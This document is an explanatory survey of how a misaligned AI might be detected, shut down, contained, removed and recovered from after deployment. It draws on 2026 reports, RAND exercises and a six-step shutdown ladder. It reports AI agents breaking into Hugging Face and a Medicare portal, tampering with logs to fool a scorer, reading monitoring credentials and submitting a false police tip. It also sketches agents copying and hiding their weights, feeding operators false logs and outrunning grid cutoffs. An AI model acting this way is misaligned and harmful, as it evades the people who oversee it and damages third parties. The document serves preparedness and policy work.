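# Whether a misaligned AI can be contained or undone after deployment

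## What recovery from a failed deployment would mean

Recovery from a failed AI deployment means regaining control of an AI system that has turned out to be dangerous after people put it to use, and repairing the damage it did. Most work on AI safety concerns prevention, which involves training systems to behave as intended, testing them, and holding back the ones that fail. If prevention fails, people could still shut the system down, cut it off from the chips and networks it needs, return it (and whatever it altered) to an earlier state, or keep hospitals, power and government running while they dealt with it. Unlike most dangerous machines, AI systems are very easy to copy, which partly determines how well any of these measures would work.

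### A model, its weights and its copies

A trained AI model is physically a file of numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with over 100 expert contributors, describes how training sets them. Developers feed the model an enormous quantity of text, images or other data rather than writing its rules by hand. Whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the model's many simple processing units. When training ends, the weights hold nearly everything the model has learned.

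A trained model is a file of weights that is far easier to copy than to create. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the main stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. If a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, it fits on a portable drive and crosses a ten-gigabit network link in about a quarter of an hour. Running it takes a few servers full of AI chips, which anyone with money can rent. Each copy is exact, so there is no master version whose destruction would disable the others.

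AI companies depend on this property to serve millions of users. A company loads the same weights onto many servers, often in several data centers, and sends each request to a server with spare capacity. It also adds other software around the model, such as a chat window, filters and tools. The model and this software together are called an AI system. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human oversight, using tools like a web browser or a command line.

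Stopping a deployed model means stopping every copy. This is usually easy because the developer controls all the servers involved. It is harder once copies run on someone else's machines, and harder still if the developer has published the weights, because no one can recall the downloaded copies.

Deployment means real use, which need not involve the public. Bengio and colleagues include a company's internal use of its own system, and the most prominent incident of 2026 shows why. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to a highly capable research model it had kept for internal use. Even if a system under evaluation is not yet deployed, these agents acted on another company's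 real computers, and whoever had to stop them faced a live incident.

### Misalignment and loss of control

A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. This can happen by accident, either because developers reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want or because the model draws the wrong lesson from good examples. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the second problem. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced identical behavior, so watching the agent could not have revealed which aim it had learned. A flaw like this can go unnoticed into deployment, and every copy of the weights will have it.

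Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Misalignment alone does not meet this definition, because a developer may notice the misaligned system and switch it off.

Older definitions use a different test, which is whether there is a "clear path" back to control. Bengio and colleagues keep that wording in their glossary, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it too. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a government knows it could stop a rogue AI by cutting power to the whole country for a month. Its path to regaining control is clear but ruinous, so it has lost control under the newer definition but arguably not under the older one. The newer test is more useful for thinking about recovery because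 it takes into account the damage the remedy would do.

The difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" also decides what kind of preparation makes sense. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its planning framework on this distinction. People need an emergency plan for cases where control is extremely costly to regain, covering whom to call, what to disconnect, and how to restore it afterwards. When control is impossible to regain, only work done beforehand can help. Gruetzemacher argues that such work can move a scenario from one category to the other. If power stations keep a physical cut-off that no software can override, for example, people can stop an AI that would otherwise have been unstoppable, though doing so would cause terrible harm.

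Whether recovery is impossible depends on both the AI system and the world around it, including how much time has passed and what people are willing to do. An agent that its developer could have stopped easily on Monday may be extremely hard to stop by Friday.

How likely any of this is remains in dispute. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control, and that experts disagreed widely about the future. They wrote that loss of control would require three conditions at once: the capability to undermine human control, a tendency to use it, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. In September the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that three very similar conditions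 had all been present in the Hugging Face breach. The Panel defines loss of control more loosely, as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People did halt the breach, so it fits the Panel's definition better than Bengio and colleagues'.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute the Panel's reading in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the breach was a failure of corporate oversight, and that treating it as a technical mystery excuses the company. An evidence review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, but considers that enough to justify continued monitoring. The corporate-oversight objection bears heavily on who should pay and how to prevent the next incident. It matters less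 for recovery, because someone has to stop the agents whether the root cause was a strange goal or a careless company. The review's finding matters more for recovery, because weaker evidence makes expensive preparations harder to justify.

### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control can range from an agent that ignores an instruction to one that nobody on Earth can stop. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to divide up this range in a playbook for Apollo Research, an AI safety organization. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 whose outcomes were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. They wanted to classify each scenario by its severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Using economic cost as a proxy for both,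 they arrived at three degrees of loss of control.

Stix and colleagues call the mildest category "Deviation" and do not regard it as loss of control. It covers events that cause some harm but are easy to contain, with losses below about $1.4 billion. That figure is an old US government threshold for a cyberattack of national significance, adjusted for inflation. The example they give is a coding agent that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing.

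"Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall into this category. In one, CyberChain Reaction, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing hospitals and ports. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

"Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction, the outcome in the remaining four scenarios.

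The scheme is helpful mainly because it stops people from using the same phrase for a deleted database and human extinction. Its boundaries are rough, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. Their cheapest scenario costs about $30 billion, so nothing in their data shows whether the lower line belongs at $1.4 billion or at ten times that. A more serious problem for the study of recovery is that, lacking separate figures, they used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. The two therefore always match on their graph, though they can differ in practice. For example, a forgotten copy of a dangerous model on a disk is extremely persistent but does no harm until something starts it.

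The three degrees also don't line up neatly with "extremely costly" and "impossible". Bounded loss of control corresponds well enough to "extremely costly". But Gruetzemacher points out that humanity could permanently lose control and still survive, in a marginal or miserable position. That outcome has no clear place among the three degrees, because Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study as too uncertain.

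### Containment, removal, recovery and resilience

Security teams already have a routine for computer break-ins. The standard version, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, starts with preparation, moves through detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and ends with a review of what went wrong. Gruetzemacher adapts it to AI. The stages are easy to confuse, and an example helps to distinguish them.

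Suppose a software company uses an AI agent to maintain its code. The agent is misaligned because it has learned to keep its work going regardless of what anyone wants. It rents machines from three cloud providers with a customer's payment details, and one weekend it copies its weights and the software it needs to run onto those machines. On Monday an engineer notices and shuts down the agent on the company's servers, but the copies on the rented machines keep running.

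This is still partly hypothetical. In February 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not reliably complete some of the steps, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks, although in at least one laboratory study a model did copy what it had been told were its own weights to a new server.

Containment means stopping the agent from spreading or doing further harm. The company calls the three providers, and they suspend the accounts and block the machines' network traffic. If no copy can now act on the outside world, containment has succeeded, even though the weights are still on the rented disks. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may not work if an AI system gains significant control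 over resources before anyone detects it. If the engineer had noticed a month later, the company might have had to call thirty providers, some of them in countries where such requests go unanswered.

Removal means finding and deleting every copy, whether it is running or not. The providers erase the three sets of machines, but the agent has also saved its weights to a storage account under another name. A stored file uses no AI chips and sends no traffic, so it is hard to notice. The agent has been contained but not removed, and the danger returns when the company, believing the incident over, lifts the restrictions. Gruetzemacher sketches a more elaborate version, in which an agent scatters pieces of its weights across people's home devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the agent once the authorities relax. He grants that an agent spread out this way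 would run very slowly. A single intact copy on a rented disk seems more likely and would still be a serious problem.

Suppose that investigators find the hidden account and every copy is gone. Recovery, meaning the restoration of services, institutions and human control, can still fail, because deleting the agent does not repair the damage it did. For weeks the agent had been editing code that the company shipped to its customers, including a hospital network, and no one knows which edits were harmless. The hospitals cannot trust their scheduling software, their backups may contain the same changes, and the staff who once did the scheduling by hand have left. Gruetzemacher adds that speed alone is a poor measure of recovery. He would judge a recovery inadequate if it restored services quickly but left power concentrated in a few hands or people unable to change course later.

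Unlike the others, resilience is a condition society must be in before the failure, not a step someone takes in response. It is the ability of essential services to withstand both the harm and the remedy, which here includes suddenly losing three cloud providers' machines. If hospitals had clean software running again after a month, but patients had died in the meantime because wards had no way of working on paper, recovery would have succeeded and resilience would have failed.

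These steps don't have to follow the listed order strictly. Gruetzemacher accepts that recovery can begin after containment alone, provided that the restrictions stay in place, and that keeping some of them indefinitely is a very expensive way to keep a surviving copy harmless. A resilient society could wait longer before reconnecting, so it could tolerate more doubt about whether removal was complete.

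### Why civil defense is the comparison

Cold War governments tried to prevent nuclear war through deterrence and diplomacy. Many also prepared for the possibility that prevention would fail, with shelters, evacuation plans, warning systems and stockpiles for civilians. Plans for recovering from a failed AI deployment also assume that prevention may fail, and civil defense is the best-documented attempt at anything similar. Its critics charged that it was futile, that it made war more likely, and that it encouraged leaders to take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

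## Noticing the failure and deciding to act in time

Unlike the start of a nuclear war, the failure of an AI system may go unnoticed. Before anyone can shut a system down, cut it off or roll it back, someone has to notice that something is wrong (detection), work out what is causing it and who is behind it (attribution), and have the authority and the will to act (decision). All of this takes time, and a misaligned system may be copying itself in the meantime.

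Each step can fail on its own. A hospital might notice strange changes in its records without knowing whether a software bug, a criminal or an AI agent had caused them. An engineer might know which agent was responsible but have no power to stop it.

All three steps went wrong at some point in the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. The breach came mainly from an internal research model that OpenAI was testing without many of the safeguards it applies to its public products, so the delays were probably longer than they would be for a product. But conditions were favorable in another respect, because one company controlled every machine the model itself ran on.

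### The Hugging Face breach, day by day

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report. The last column counts from July 11, when the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before or after July 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | about 46 before |
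| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the tests need not stop | 14 before |
| July 5 | Another alert follows an outage, and OpenAI takes the affected service offline | 6 before |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests | 4 before |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0 to 2 after |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible | 5 after |
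| July 19 | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests | 8 after |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach, informs Hugging Face and begins containment | 9 after |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its role | 10 after |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model | 18 after |

On June 27, detection and attribution both worked. OpenAI says that responders traced the alert to agents in one cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were leaving one another messages and using a shared service to move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The staff's judgment is easier to understand given that the test measured how well agents could hack,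 so some suspicious traffic would be expected even if nothing was wrong.

The July 5 response went wrong for a different reason. OpenAI staff had already come across the message board at least twice, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that it existed or why it mattered. They treated the episode as a security problem in one piece of software, fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and restarted the tests two days later. The agents were back on the internet the day after the restart.

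Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the monitoring systems never alerted the researchers running the tests. OpenAI noticed something only on July 19, eight days after the break-in began and six days after it ended, and did so partly by luck. The alert concerned separate activity against OpenAI's own network, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left that network alone, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

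Two other details suggest that detection could have been even harder. Axios reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for sensors belonging to its security monitoring tool. An agent trying to hide might have used these credentials to keep the tool from detecting it. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that studied the agents' transcripts, also told Forlini that the agents had worked hard to tamper with the logs of their own actions. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but human investigators rely on logs too.

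Hugging Face had the opposite problem, because it detected the attack but did not know whose AI agent was responsible. According to The Record, the company caught and contained the attack itself, reported it to law enforcement, and announced on July 16 that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

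The two companies linked the agents to the break-in on July 20. OpenAI's responders had found some Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own attack. Attribution took nine days from the start of the break-in but only about one day from OpenAI's alert, because both companies had kept their evidence and were willing to compare it. It would have taken longer if the developer had had something to hide, or if the agents had been running on machines rented under a false name.

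Hugging Face's investigators also had trouble getting an AI model to help analyze the attack logs. Tom's Hardware reports that two of Anthropic's models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The investigators instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Developers could prevent such refusals by arranging access for incident responders in advance.

OpenAI acted within hours of attribution. On July 20 responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, blocked the test from running, and at first cut off all outbound network access for the affected workloads. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of models and locked away the weights. Six days later they found another version still in use. Although OpenAI had full control of its own machines, it needed ten days from the alert to switch off the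 last version it has reported.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since made pausing the default response to its most severe alerts. Its monitoring system now pages staff at any hour, and the company aims to notify them within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so the pause should come about an hour after the flag. After the June 27 alert, OpenAI took 22 days to begin stopping the tests for good.

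Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the tests unless someone can show that nothing is wrong. In June the tests continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop them. The June alert was genuine, so responders could not have dismissed it as false, but the rule would have applied only if they had classed the alert as severe. In August OpenAI was still working out which behaviors should trigger which response. It was also specifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. Restart approval deserves as much attention as the authority to stop a run, since the breach came four days after a restart.

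OpenAI adds that if its current monitors had been running in July, they would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. The estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behavior. A day's notice would also have helped only if people had acted on it, and OpenAI had already received a real alert two weeks before the breach.

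How well the rule would work elsewhere depends on the harm a pause would cause. Pausing an experiment wastes some computing time. If a city relied on an AI system to dispatch ambulances, every pause for a false alarm could hurt someone, and the operator would be tempted to classify fewer alerts as severe. To use a 30-minute rule, the city would need a manual fallback and clarity about who may legally order the pause.

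Human responders may also be too slow. OpenAI is building tools to end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert, and says it eventually wants shutdown to be fully autonomous in severe cases. Full autonomy would remove the delay, but also the chance for a person to recognize a false alarm first.

### Telling the people affected

In two other incidents in 2026, the affected organizations didn't learn for nearly twelve weeks that an AI agent had interfered with their systems. Until an organization knows about the interference, it can't check its backups, replace its passwords or look for changes the agent left behind.

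On June 18 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian, TechCrunch and OpenAI's own statement, OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing older tests after the Hugging Face breach, and emailed Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, on September 10, 84 days after the intrusion. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that this was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

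For about eight of those twelve weeks, OpenAI had not detected the incident. For the remaining four, it knew but had not told the victim. The company says it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, and concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A one-line message naming the affected server would have been enough for the agency to start its own checks.

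The Australian side then lost more time. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The staff read the email on September 11, told the country's cyber intelligence agency on September 15, and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22, twelve days after OpenAI sent it. No one had agreed beforehand where such a warning should go or how urgently to treat it.

In the other case, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages on July 18, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model used it to submit a false tip about an unsolved homicide. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes how the model posed as a person who might have information. Anthropic told the police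 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

Hugging Face heard from OpenAI much sooner, nine days after the break-in started. But it had already detected the attack itself and made it public, which gave OpenAI's investigators something to compare their evidence with. In the Australian and Philadelphia cases, the developer broke the news. Three incidents are too few to establish a pattern, but small, quiet intrusions may well take the longest to discover.

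### Who players blamed in RAND's exercises

A national emergency would make attribution harder and errors more damaging. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted about two hours and had 11 to 14 players. Current or former US government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The players acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

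The exercise had two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

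In all four runs, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The players recognized that the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation. Acting on a wrong guess in the first week might therefore prevent the United States from responding correctly in the second.

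They did find some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" options. These were strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These are sensible first steps for a government that can't yet tell whether an AI or an enemy state is responsible.

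The players lacked several things they wanted. They wanted to switch off only the riskiest machines, but doubted that the government could do this or even knew which machines were in use. They asked for a way to analyze an unfamiliar AI model quickly, to learn who owned it, and to tell an accident from an attack. They also wanted backup systems for essential services and a back channel to China, set up before any crisis. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed them toward more aggressive action.

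In two of the runs, the players discussed what to ask of the public. Some favored something like civil defense, in which civilians might destroy potentially dangerous machines. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover, and the players never reached agreement.

Many players thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible. That conclusion deserves little weight because, in the scenario, the agents had already spread everywhere before anyone could act. The finding about attribution is more reliable because it follows from a real conflict between the available responses and would hold for a much less capable AI.

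By July 16, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had breached its systems but not whether a person had sent the agent, a complication that the exercise left out. It went to the police. Its chief executive said he believed there had been no malicious intent only after OpenAI came forward. Between rival states, the victim might not believe such an admission, since a government that had ordered an attack would have good reason to blame a runaway AI. This strengthens the players' case for a back channel, through which the two sides could agree in advance on what evidence they would accept.

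### Agreeing in advance on what counts as an emergency

A year before the breach, Somani and colleagues had warned that there was no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Governments and developers had not agreed on which AI capabilities were dangerous or which warning signs mattered most. Detection relied largely on pre-release tests and developers' own monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators. Models might also behave differently in tests than in use.

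To improve detection, the RAND study recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for recognizing it, and share more information, including about who is using large amounts of compute. For escalation, it recommends that developers write clear protocols and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider making incident reports mandatory and set up channels for company employees to raise concerns safely. For containment, it recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible measures and fund research into better ones.

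The events of 2026 most clearly support the advice on escalation. On June 27, OpenAI's staff had the facts but no agreed threshold to compare them with, and the internal team's observations from late May did not reach the people who needed them. A rehearsed protocol might have helped both times.

The case for mandatory reporting is less certain. Services Australia, the victim of the Medicare breach, already has to report serious data breaches to a regulator. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* cites an audit which found that the agency made 117 of its 165 such reports over seven years at least 50 days after learning of the breach. A duty to report may achieve little unless someone enforces a deadline.

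In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposed a warning scale for AI in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). The paper borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for approaching threats. It lists seven behaviors to look for: scheming, manipulation, deception, resisting shutdown or correction, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing a goal that training instilled by mistake, and gradually drifting out of alignment. The scale has a baseline and five warning levels above it, and the level depends on where these behaviors appear and how serious they are.

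| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | No sign of the behaviors anywhere |
| 1 (low) | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 (medium) | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same behavior |
| 3 (high) | Consistent patterns across different deployments, two or more behaviors in the same system, or growing sophistication |
| 4 (severe) | Widespread incidents with concealment and measurable harm, or systems that act outside their limits and undermine safeguards |
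| 5 (emergency) | Controls have failed, corrections do not work and harm is occurring on a large scale, or an AI is pursuing its own aims with cascading effects |

The scale also marks the point after which people can no longer return the systems to a safe state without destructive measures. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that the systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that at the critical levels AI may act so fast that people have too little time to contain a problem after noticing it. The scale is therefore most useful at its lower levels, where people still have time to respond.

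The paper takes no position on which level the world had reached in early 2026. The Hugging Face breach shows how hard it can be to judge the level. The agents were taking part in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but they were also acting far outside their limits and undermining safeguards on another company's live systems, which suggests Level 4. The scale treats research and real use as separate, but agents with internet access can move from one to the other during a test. It also doesn't specify what to do at each level, so a responder who identified the right level would still have to decide how to act.

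### Whether monitoring will keep working

Any threshold is useful only if people can see what an AI system is doing. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that the most capable models are becoming harder to monitor. Earlier that year it had interviewed 25 experts about how oversight might degrade. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* explains that overseers need to audit models before deployment, monitor them in use, and investigate incidents. Overseers detect a failure through monitoring and attribute it through investigation, so a model that hides its workings could delay both.

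This is a particular problem for OpenAI's remedy, which depends heavily on reading chains of thought. Monitors that might have given a day's warning in July 2026 could give less with a later model that does more of its reasoning where they can't read it. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities. If she is right, responders will increasingly have to choose between pausing systems on weak evidence, often unnecessarily, and waiting for proof that may arrive too late.

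## Shutdown: turning the system off

Shutdown means stopping an AI system from running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that a powerful AI system runs on many computers and can't be turned off at a single plug. Responders have to decide how much to turn off.

| What goes off | Who can do it | How fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
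| One session or agent | The user, the company deploying it, or the developer | Seconds, if they know which one to stop | Every other copy of the model, and anything the agent has started elsewhere |
| A whole model | The developer | Hours, on machines it controls | The developer's other models, and copies on other people's machines |
| A data center | Its operator | Minutes if the operator is willing, much longer if a court has to order it | Copies in other data centers |
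| The power supply | A utility or grid operator | Moments to throw the switch, but US authorities have no fast legal way to order it | The whole data center, until its backup generators run out of fuel |

Companies already sell tools for the narrowest kind of shutdown. According to Axios, Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, which is plausible for credentials the company knows about. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, so it matters whether the agent can access the switch.

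Anthropic showed in June 2026 how quickly a developer can withdraw a model. On June 12, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for every customer. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that this took only hours. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

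Conditions for the shutdown were about as easy as they could be. The models had been public for three days, Anthropic controlled access to them, and the models were not resisting. The government was worried about people misusing them, so locking customers out was enough. If a model is itself misaligned, the developer also has to stop the copies its own staff are using. Those can be harder to find, as OpenAI learned after the Hugging Face breach.

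### The six-step ladder

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, sets out six responses to an out-of-control AI, from the most precise to the most costly. It covers what US authorities could legally do and gives a reason why each step might fail.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company deploying the system | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
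| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
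| 5. Force a network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, data center operators | Authorities would have to reach many private companies, could miss a path, and have only untested or ill-suited legal powers |
| 6. Disconnect the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the agent uses computers outside the United States |

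Some evidence already points to trouble with the first two steps. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. Half the attacks evaded the monitor every time, and only eight were caught every time. The attacks were specially designed, so the figures don't measure how often the monitor would miss ordinary misbehavior. On the second step, Colgan and colleagues note that agents in testing have acquired and used accounts their operators didn't know about.

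Cutting the grid becomes relevant only if the earlier steps fail. Colgan and colleagues think this could happen in four ways. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act because the AI is operating autonomously. The AI may have used the system's own credentials and monitoring against the people in charge. Or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control.

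These four failures are not independent, so it would be a mistake to multiply their probabilities. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown, falsifying what the monitors show, or compromising the computers that would carry out the order. In the Hugging Face breach, agents had some of the access this would require. By July 19, according to OpenAI, they had full administrator access to a research cluster that supported its virtual machines. OpenAI still stopped them, and has not reported that they used this access to resist.

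### An agent on leased hardware

Colgan and colleagues think a power cutoff would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on identifiable hardware. Officials might ignore the legal obstacles if civilization were threatened, but they would probably feel bound by them in a smaller emergency.

In the example, a developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm without publishing the weights. The firm fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, for commercial cyber operations. It runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data center, a building whose operator rents space and power to many customers.

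Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach, and the second step of the ladder fails. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders can respond. Meanwhile, it feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

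The developer can't shut the agent down either. Its license limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no way to operate the fine-tuned agent or the machines running it. The third step of the ladder therefore fails even if the developer is willing to act.

That leaves the data center operator, which could turn off the leased machines. But it would be cutting off a paying customer whose records look clean, based on outsiders' claims, so it might reasonably want a court order first. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private firms don't act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts.

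Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. The example assumes that the agent can't do this, but an agent with secret access to hundreds of organizations may well have somewhere else to run. A local shutdown would work only if the agent couldn't copy its weights, or if none of those organizations had the AI chips to run them. Finding the agent may also be difficult, because the places where it could run are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the places that could have produced it.

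### Why backup power defeats a grid cutoff

Data centers are built to keep running through power failures. When the grid supply fails, batteries immediately power the computers until on-site generators start. The same thing would happen if a utility cut the supply on purpose.

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Wharton (2026) lists events of this kind on July 10, 2024, February 17, 2025 and July 22, 2026 in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation to the operating committee of PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States.

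In the 2024 event, six successive faults struck the grid in an area of Virginia crowded with data centers. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but about 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared, all of it from data centers. NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, learned from the owners that the data centers had switched to their backup systems (*Incident Review*). They stayed off the grid for hours, partly because staff had to reconnect many of them by hand, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off*.

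The 2026 event was the largest PJM had seen. On July 22, a transmission line in Northern Virginia failed, and about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power, according to Wharton. PJM says data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected first, which raised the voltage on the grid, and the high voltage then caused another 1,099 megawatts of demand to disconnect. A government that cut off several large data centers at once might cause a similar disturbance unless it warned the grid operator.

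These events are imperfect tests of a deliberate cutoff. The American Public Power Association explains that in 2024 the data centers' own controls disconnected them, without any action by the utility. The events show that the switch to backup power works on a large scale, but not how long a data center could keep running if the authorities kept the grid off and stopped fuel deliveries. US officials seem to expect data centers to manage without the grid for a while. Hale (2026) reports in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that the Energy Department told data centers on the East Coast to run on their own generators during a heatwave in July 2026.

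Even a few hours could be too long. Weights can cross a fast network link in minutes, so an agent with another place to run could copy itself there long before the generators run out of fuel. To stop the computers sooner, someone inside the building has to disconnect them from the generators. That requires the operator's cooperation or a legal order to enter, which is the fourth step of the ladder.

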